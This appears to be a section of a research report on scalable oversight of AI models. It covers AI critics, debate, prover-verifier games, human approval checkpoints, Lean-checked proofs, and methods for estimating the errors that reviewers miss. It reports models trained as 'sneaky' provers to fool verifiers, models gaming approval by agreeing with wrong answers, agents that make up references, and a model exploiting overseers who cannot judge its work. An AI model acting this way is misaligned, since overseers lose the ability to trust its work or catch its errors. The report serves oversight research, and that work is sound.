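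*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared several newer models with a human evaluator on papers about microbes and cancer. The evaluator had found four errors in how results were presented. GPT-5 found only one of these, but it also found three that the evaluator had missed, so each found four of the seven found in total. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a person and a model can have different blind spots, in which case using both helps even if neither is better.

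*AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that the latest models draw most of their criticism from a paper's appendix. The study did not test whether the criticisms were valid. If the main argument gets less attention as a result, a paper could pass an AI review with its most important error undetected. An AI reviewer that imitated people perfectly would also miss the errors that people miss. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes judging AI reviewers by the planted errors they detect as well as by how closely their reviews resemble human ones.

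### Help from one model or from two opponents

Besides having a critic examine a finished answer, people can question a model while they work out the answer themselves. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialist exams. Others were about a roughly 5,000-word story, with five minutes to answer.

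| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

The people did better than the model partly because they learned to question it well. They asked for single facts before asking for an answer, restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself, and requested quotations that they could look up in the story. But their confidence rose more than their accuracy. On exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and accuracy from 57% to 75%. The group's combined votes on exam questions were wrong 19% of the time even at the highest level of confidence. Some participants had accepted plausible-sounding false claims that they couldn't check.

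The experiment had only four people on each task. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each group who scored over 80% alone and so needed little help. They also revealed the right answer after each question, which let participants learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Someone supervising a model on questions nobody can answer wouldn't get that feedback.

In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Each model is meant to expose the other's false claims. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using the same collection of stories as Wen and colleagues. The debaters could read the story but the judges could not. A tool showed the judges which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, which argued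 for the wrong answer half the time.

| Help available | Human judges right | AI judges right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the arguments more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions and choosing the one another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate when they heard two debaters, but less accurate when they heard a single adviser, because it helped wrong answers more than right ones. Selecting for approval can therefore expose errors or hide them, depending on whether the judge also hears from an opponent whose task is to find them.

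This result depends on the quotation tool, because without it the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. The trained model in Wen and colleagues' reading task made up evidence, and many evaluators believed it even though they had the passage. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study lacked only information, and a judge who lacks the skill to follow an argument may get less from hearing the other side.

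Later tests have had mixed results. On factual claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. The paper also reports a gain on related topics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is not evidence of a real effect. Its finding that weaker AI judges do not correct their judgments through debate conflicts with the large gains for AI judges in Khan and colleagues' study.

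*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a debate between models made no difference when people checked facts, whether the AI's verdict was right or wrong. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored the debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that judges were hard to help when they could see the output of an AI they knew was usually right. Debate seems to work best when judges start without a verdict and each side can produce evidence the judges trust.

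### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also train the model itself to produce work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The model got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

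So errors can become harder to detect even when the reward comes from an accurate answer key. No person rated the answers, so raters' blind spots can't explain this. The reward depended only on the model's final answer, so nothing kept the reasoning readable. The decline was largest on problems the model could not solve reliably, where people most need to check its work.

To keep solutions readable, the researchers trained two models in alternation.

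1. They trained a small *verifier* to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. They trained a larger *prover* in two roles. In its helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In its "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier found convincing.
3. They trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions from both roles, and repeated the process.

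By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those from the untrained prover, and more of the solutions were correct. But the prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, a shortfall the researchers call a "legibility tax". The method worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but failed when the verifier was as large as the prover or ten thousand times smaller.

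### What happens when training continues against the assistant

All these aids have the same potential weakness. Training removes the errors they help raters notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones the aids miss too.

In the worked example of sorting, 4.0 noticeable and 15.5 obscure errors remained after five rounds of training, and the rater would miss 14.3 of them on average. Suppose an assistant now raises the detection rate for half of the obscure errors from 0.1 to 0.9. Missed errors fall immediately to about 8.1, and to about 5.4 after five more rounds. By then, the assistant doesn't help with about nine in ten of the remaining errors. Missed errors have fallen by more than half since the assistant was introduced, but a developer looking at the errors that remain might conclude that it had stopped working.

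The greater danger is displacement, where removed errors come back in a form that the assistant also misses. In this example, the last five rounds would bring no net benefit if this happened to a little over a quarter of the errors they removed.

Kirchner and colleagues show that this kind of displacement is possible. To test their verifiers, they trained some sneaky provers using only the verifier's approval as a reward. Against small verifiers from the early rounds, the share of correct solutions could fall below 20% while the approval score rose. Larger verifiers and those from later rounds took longer to fool. Retraining the checker on the errors that fool it therefore helps, but the researchers had an answer key to identify those errors. The provers also started in a role designed to deceive, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would have this effect.

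*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to produce the rewards, which brings it closer to ordinary training. It also cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, debate succeeded most often, but all four games became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

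One proposal is to use AI assistants to help people check AI assistants. Leike describes a process in which people first train a model on tasks they can judge alone, then use it to help them judge harder tasks, and so on. He considers knowing when to trust the assistant a central unsolved problem. A model might detect that a task is too hard for its current overseers to judge and exploit this.

Bowkis and colleagues raise two further objections that would apply even if every assistant were honest. Many oversight methods break a hard question into parts that people can judge, then combine the answers. But experts may still disagree about some of the parts, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether a new model is scheming. Breaking up the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in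 safety research.

Their other objection is that even correct judgements about the parts of a claim can be hard to combine. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so the conclusion holds if every step does. But evidence about an AI system's safety comes as probabilities, and many of these depend on the same assumptions, as in the earlier example of ten papers. A judge could therefore assess every part correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

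To reduce this problem, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results. Developers would score the agent by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from those results. People would then have fewer dependencies to track. But if the original conclusions were wrong, results that faithfully condensed them would presumably be wrong too.

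### Checkpoints where a person can stop the work

People can also focus their limited attention on a few points where a mistake would spoil everything that follows. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested this on AI-written social science. In 100 runs, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out a whole study without human approval. In another 100, fixed programs handled the data and the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish. Three experts who didn't know which version they were reading found critical failures in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the others.

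The table sorts the failed runs by their most serious problem. "Weak causal argument" means the data and method could not support the claim that one thing caused another.

| Main problem | No checkpoints | Checkpoints and fixed programs |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up references or facts | 21 | 3 |
| Conclusions that don't match the results | 18 | 3 |
| Question that the data can't answer | 17 | 4 |
| Weak causal argument | 15 | 5 |
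| Faulty data handling | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 72 | 16 |

Every common type of failure became rarer with checkpoints, but by different amounts. The largest group changed from made-up material to weak causal arguments. Sorting would produce this change, since a made-up reference is easy to check and a causal argument takes judgement. But with only 16 failures, the change could be due to chance.

The researchers counted a run as a success if a person refused to approve the study, because the bad study went no further. The experts found the causal argument credible in only 65 of the 100 supervised runs. At least 19 of the other 35 did not count as failures, so a person must have stopped them. Under this rule, a person who rejected everything would have a failure rate of zero. The 16% is therefore best read as the share of runs in which a serious error got through, and it is a weaker measure of the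 quality of the research.

The fixed programs also helped reduce failures. In a smaller test with 20 runs per version, the failure rate was 70% with neither safeguard, 45% with only the human checkpoints, 35% with only the fixed programs and 20% with both. In one case, a fixed program that ran a statistical test showed that a study's central assumption was false. The AI reviewers played down the problem in early drafts, and it took repeated reviews before they treated it as a reason not to publish. The person in charge then refused to approve the study, so it could not go ahead.

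### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a program can take over nearly all the checking. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second without stopping. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, reports in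 *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines.

People didn't have to follow the argument to know that it was correct, but they still had to judge whether the statement in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The hypothesis says that all zeros of the zeta function lie on a particular line, apart from a known set of exceptions. A reader has to confirm that the Lean version defines the zeta function, the line and the exceptions correctly, and that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. Any specialist can do this, and it is much less work than checking millions of steps.

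Most work is harder to specify precisely. Software developers can prove that a program meets a specification, but the specification may leave something out. In Zhao and colleagues' password example, a proof that the program accepts the right passwords and rejects the wrong ones would not have revealed the flaw, which lay in how quickly the program replied. The error is then in the specification, and a person has to notice that something is missing. Nobody yet knows how to write a claim such as "this model is not scheming" in a form that a computer could check.

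### Telling the model how reliable each judgement was

The remaining approach tries to stop the model from learning the mistakes that raters will make. In evaluation-conditioned training, which Harris and colleagues proposed in August 2026, each training example comes with a description of the evaluator, including how easily the evaluator can be misled. After training, developers tell the model that a reliable evaluator will judge its work. If the model has learned how its rewards depended on the evaluator's weaknesses, it may behave well when told that the evaluator has none.

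The researchers tested the idea on sums of one-digit numbers. A user proposed an answer, and a small model had to say whether it was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so or *s* points for agreeing with the user. *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, so agreeing with a wrong answer sometimes earned more than rejecting it. The researchers gave one group of models a label stating how suggestible the evaluator was, gave another group labels in random order, and gave a third no labels. After training, they tested the first two groups with a label of 0%, lower than any used in training.

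| Training | Wrong answers the model accepted | Variation between runs (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 2.3 points |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 5.0 points |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 15.8 points |

The shuffled labels made no difference, so the improvement came from the information the correct labels gave about the model's rewards. But the improvement was unreliable, since only six of the nine runs with correct labels learned to respond strongly to them. The other three stayed close to the original model, which accepted 47.4% of wrong answers. If those three still accepted about 47%, the other six must have averaged about 9%.

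In their other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles and then asked it to write for an unbiased evaluator. With correct labels describing the slant, 64.8% of its answers were even-handed, compared with 49.8% without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented a little less than half of the damage. The articles and the evaluation came from closely related AI models, which may have affected the scores.

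Even a small model can usually add two one-digit numbers, so the arithmetic test only required the model to use knowledge it already had. The method can't supply a fact the model lacks. It also depends on developers knowing how their evaluators go wrong. Developers can truthfully say in the label that a rater had three minutes or no training in the subject. But if every available expert shared a misconception, as physicists once did about the aether, nobody would know to mention it.

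## How evaluators can estimate the errors their reviewers miss

The easiest way to follow a model's progress is to count the errors that reviewers report, but this count can fall either because the model makes fewer errors or because reviewers notice a smaller share of them. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Reviewers approve 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The table compares this model with two possible successors.

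| Per 1,000 answers | Original model | More convincing model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 900 | 946 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Answers that reviewers report as wrong | 115 | 85 | 85 |
| Wrong answers that reviewers approve | 30 | 60 | 16 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 3.4% | 6.6% | 1.8% |

Reviewers report 85 errors for each successor, down from 115 for the original model, so nobody could use the reports to tell the two successors apart. The more accurate one makes just over half as many errors as the original. The more convincing one makes as many errors as the original, but reviewers miss twice as many of them.

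Checkers' false positive rates can change by more than this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, cites one that worked without an answer key and accepted 32% of a weaker model's wrong answers but 83% of a stronger model's. The review also warns that tests on a fixed set of answers may understate how often a model in training produces errors its checker approves, though nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning. An evaluator therefore can't measure a checker once and apply the result to later models.

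### Planting errors

Evaluators can plant errors and see how many the reviewers find. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 80%. If they also find 60 errors that nobody planted, those 60 are presumably about 80% of the real ones. That suggests 75 real errors in all, of which reviewers missed 15.

The estimate of missed errors is too low if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. If the 60 real errors that reviewers found are only half of the total, they missed another 60. This bias is likely because training tends to remove the real errors that reviewers can detect, but doesn't filter the planted ones. The bias should also grow with each round of training, unless evaluators plant errors that are harder to spot each time.

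The estimate also depends on the mix of planted errors. Suppose the 50 planted errors were 40 wrong numbers, of which reviewers caught 38, and 10 reversed trends, of which they caught 2, while the 60 real errors they found were 38 wrong numbers and 22 reversed trends. Estimating each kind separately gives 40 wrong numbers and 110 reversed trends, or 150 real errors instead of 75. An estimate based on two detected trends is very rough, so evaluators should plant more of whatever reviewers find hard. Even this fails for reversed trends in Alharbi's audit of AI reviewers, because the models caught none of the planted ones. If reviewers find no errors of a kind, planted or real, there could be any number of real ones.

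Detection rates also don't carry over well from one field to another. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one set-up of GPT-5.5 found 81% of the errors planted in machine learning papers but only 61% of those planted in astrophysics papers. If it found 60 real errors in a set of astrophysics papers, an evaluator would estimate 74 errors in total using the machine learning rate and 98 using the astrophysics rate.

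Evaluators can make planted errors more realistic by copying real ones. Before testing PhD-level specialists, Huang and colleagues studied the mistakes that AI models make in research reports and grouped them by whether the model had gone wrong in gathering sources, analysing them or generalising from them. They then altered real sentences to reproduce each type, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. Confirming that such a change has made a sentence false is much easier than checking an unfamiliar claim. But the method can only copy types of mistake that somebody has already noticed.

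A model trained to deceive a checker might supply subtler errors. Kirchner and colleagues trained such a model, which they call a "sneaky" prover, and suggest using it to train AI critics. In a pilot study, people judged its wrong solutions less accurately with each round of training. But the same ten people saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

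### Comparing two reviewers

In 1975 the mathematician George Pólya proposed a method that doesn't require planting anything. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose a text contains *e* errors, and two proofreaders find each one with probabilities *p* and *q*. The first finds about *a* = *pe* errors and the second about *b* = *qe*. If they work independently, they have about *c* = *pqe* in common, so

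*e* ≈ *ab*/*c*

If one reviewer finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the formula gives an estimate of 60 errors in total. Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain.

But if the text contains another 30 errors that neither reviewer can see, the true total is 90. The values of *a*, *b* and *c* don't change, so the estimate is still 60. The method therefore leaves out the errors that matter most here, those that reviewers in general can't detect. Bowkis and colleagues expect human reviewers to share systematic biases, and AI reviewers with similar training data may share others.

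Reviewers who influence each other also make the estimate too low. In a pilot for Huang and colleagues' study, second annotators from a slightly different speciality often deferred to the first. If deference raised the number of shared errors from 20 to 26, the formula would give a total of about 46 errors. The reviewers would have found 44 different errors, so they would seem to have missed only about two.

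The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look in different places. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that human and AI reviewers of research papers flagged largely different paragraphs. If one reviewer listed 40 errors and another listed 30, with only 10 on both lists, the formula would give an estimate of 120 errors in total. Pairing a person with a model is still a good way to find more errors, but the formula may then overestimate how many are left.

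False alarms also inflate the estimate, because an invented error lengthens one list and almost never appears on the other. Ecologists who count animals by their genes have the same problem when a laboratory mistake creates a "ghost" animal that is never caught again. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a formula for the case where one list is complete and correct. If the other list contains *T* items, of which *M* are real, the estimate is too high by a factor of *T*/*M*. If an AI critic reported 40 errors and half were invented, the estimate would be twice as high as it should be. Somebody therefore has to confirm each reported error first. Software inspectors, who have used this method for decades, also need to do this.

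Evaluators should also record which errors each reviewer found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers estimates for cases where inspectors recorded only how many defects they found, but notes that knowing the overlap between their findings should make estimates more precise.

### Rechecking a random sample

Experts with no time limit can look for errors that nobody thought to plant and that both ordinary reviewers overlooked. They should draw their sample at random from the answers that reviewers approved, because those answers contain the missed errors.

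Suppose they recheck 200 of the more convincing model's 915 approved answers and find 13 wrong. That rate of 6.5% suggests about 60 missed errors in all, though with a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 90. Experts would have to recheck more than 700 approved answers from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 3.4% to 6.6%. At an hour per answer, that would take over 1,400 hours. For comparison, Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 expert-hours for a benchmark of 944 claims.

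Evaluators can still estimate an error rate from a smaller check. For *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), a test of how well models extract evidence from financial reports, two financial experts independently reviewed a tenth of the items, drawn from every language, format and type of data. They corrected 1.3% of the numbers in one task and 2.1% of the facts in another. The remaining items kept their automatic labels, so the check left most of the errors in place.

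Experts miss errors too, so this estimate is too low. If they catch only 80% of the errors in their sample, the sample contains about 16 errors rather than the 13 they found, and the true rate is about 8%. Evaluators can measure the share that experts catch by hiding planted errors among the answers they recheck.

Rechecking only the answers that an AI agent disputes saves time, but it misses mistakes that the reviewer and agent share, because these cause no dispute. Huang and colleagues' specialists worked this way after their first pass, and the number of claims needing their attention fell from 621 to 361, then 247 and 182. But on 11.2% of the hidden items, the specialist and an agent were both wrong, and the specialist corrected none of these. Evaluators should therefore add some undisputed answers to the sample.

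### Waiting for later evidence

Some questions have no known answer when the model responds but will have one later. An evaluator can save the model's answers and the reviewers' verdicts, then check both once the correct answers are known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a quicker version that uses research finished after a model's training data ends, because the results already exist but can't be in that data.

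Suppose reviewers approve 200 predictions about experiments, and scientists run 80 of those experiments within a year. If 12 of the 80 predictions were wrong, the error rate is 15%, which would suggest 30 errors among the 200 if the 80 were a random sample. But scientists don't choose experiments at random. If they ran the easier ones, and the other 120 predictions are wrong twice as often, then 36 of those are wrong too, and reviewers missed 48 errors in total.

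Unlike the other methods, this one can sometimes reveal errors that no reviewer could have detected at the time, such as belief in the aether. But evaluators would have had to wait 25 years to find that error in an essay written in 1880. A developer who has to decide next month whether to release a model can use only answers that arrive by then.

Later evidence also makes a question a less reliable test of future models, which may learn the answer from their training data. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems for *TheoPhysEval* and asked the contributors to delay publishing their solutions. A solution to one problem still appeared in print after the tests, and the researchers expect more to follow.

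### When the ground truth is wrong

All these estimates depend on correctly identifying which answers are errors. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 5% of the 1,000 questions at the start of this section. It would then mark 45 of the 900 right answers as wrong. Reviewers approve about 43 of those, which are then miscounted as missed errors. The original model would seem to have 73 missed errors instead of 30, and the more convincing model 103 instead of 60. The faulty key makes reviewers look worse than they are and hides much of the change, because missed errors appear to rise by about 40% when they actually doubled.

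Answer keys with this many faults are common. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up parts of fifteen popular tests. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model had apparently got wrong. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the cleaning cut the average number of apparent errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3, which means bad questions and labels had accounted for 77% of them. The share was 48% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and only 10% on a test of what pronouns refer to.

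The remaining errors were real, and some followed a pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was asked how many six-seat buses were needed to carry 4,422 students. It correctly calculated that the answer was exactly 737, then rounded up to 738 because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. A developer who assumed that the last few errors on an old test were all bad labels would have missed this pattern.

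Exams written by experts have similar faults. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had failed several of their problems. They then consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems and found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. The corrections showed that the model had been right in all these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger audit of six physics tests. On four of them, physicists examined questions for which the graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts wrote the questions for one of the four, HLE-Physics, which is part of the test Humanity's Last Exam. The other three draw on existing exercises and exams.

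| Test | Questions apparently failed | Fault in the question or key | Grader rejected a right answer | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The physicists blamed the model for only 12 of the 250 failures. In one question about the tension in a rope, the automatic grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6*P*/18. Ansari and colleagues also cite an audit by FutureHouse. According to its title, about 30% of the answers in the chemistry and biology parts of Humanity's Last Exam are likely wrong.

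But an audit of apparent failures can only find right answers that were marked wrong. If the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key, their answers match and nobody investigates. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their count of faulty questions is a minimum. Such an audit can raise a model's score but never lower it, because the missed errors stay undetected.

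For two other expert-written tests, Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine every question in the sample, regardless of how the model had answered. They found faults in 30 of 50 questions on CMT-Benchmark and 21 of 56 on CritPt. One CritPt question allowed two conventions that gave energies differing by a factor of four. On CMT-Benchmark, the physicists repaired nearly all the faulty questions instead of removing them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%. This audit is better evidence that the original score was too low, because it could also have exposed wrong answers that matched a wrong answer key. Any key used to count missed errors needs the same check, including on questions where the model, the key and the reviewers all agree.

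### An experiment that could separate the three views

None of these methods alone shows whether training removed, moved or created the errors the method measures. A fairly small experiment could show this for errors that experts can check.

1. Save copies of one model (*checkpoints*) before training on human feedback and at several points during it. Give another copy the same amount of further training without the feedback, for comparison.
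2. Ask every copy the same questions. Keep these out of training, and have experts check the whole answer key.
3. Show the answers in random order to reviewers who don't know which copy wrote them. Give some reviewers three minutes per answer, and give others unlimited time and access to sources.
4. Sort the first checkpoint's errors into kinds, such as wrong dates or misquoted sources. Record how often the timed reviewers notice each kind, and divide the kinds into easy and hard to notice.
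5. At every later checkpoint, count the errors of each kind and the share that each group of reviewers misses.

Evaluators have to keep the division into easy and hard errors fixed after the first checkpoint. Otherwise, a kind of error that became harder to notice would move from the easy group to the hard one, and easy errors would seem to have disappeared while new hard ones appeared.

Suppose timed reviewers initially notice only 10% of misquoted sources. If misquotations then decline no faster than that detection rate can explain, the result fits sorting. A much faster decline points to spillover and an increase points to displacement, provided the copy trained without feedback doesn't show the same change. Evaluators could detect better-disguised errors by repeating Wen and colleagues' comparison on questions that successive checkpoints get wrong in the same way.

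If the untimed reviewers still catch the errors that timed reviewers have begun to miss, developers can fix the problem by paying for more careful checking. If the untimed reviewers also start missing more errors, training has made the errors harder to find even for people who take their time.

With a reliable answer key, evaluators already know which answers are wrong, so the experiment takes much less work than rechecking approved answers. They need about 40 wrong answers from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 30% to 60%. If the model is right 90% of the time, that takes roughly 400 questions per checkpoint. They would need about 40 wrong answers in each group to compare easy and hard errors, and more to detect smaller changes.

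Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The closest is a study of school mathematics by Kirchner and colleagues, in which 75 people made nearly 16,000 timed judgements of solutions. The researchers included solutions from a model at the start of training, after 3,000 steps and after 7,000 steps, and mixed these checkpoints at random. But they rewarded the model for correct answers instead of human approval, had no untimed reviewers, and did not group errors by how easy they were to notice. A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), still lists studies with human evaluators as future work.

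Wen and colleagues trained models on rewards that imitated human approval, but they compared only two versions of each model, and all their evaluators had a time limit. A new study could use the public versions of Tulu 3 from just before and just after preference training as two of its checkpoints, so the main expense would be the reviewers.
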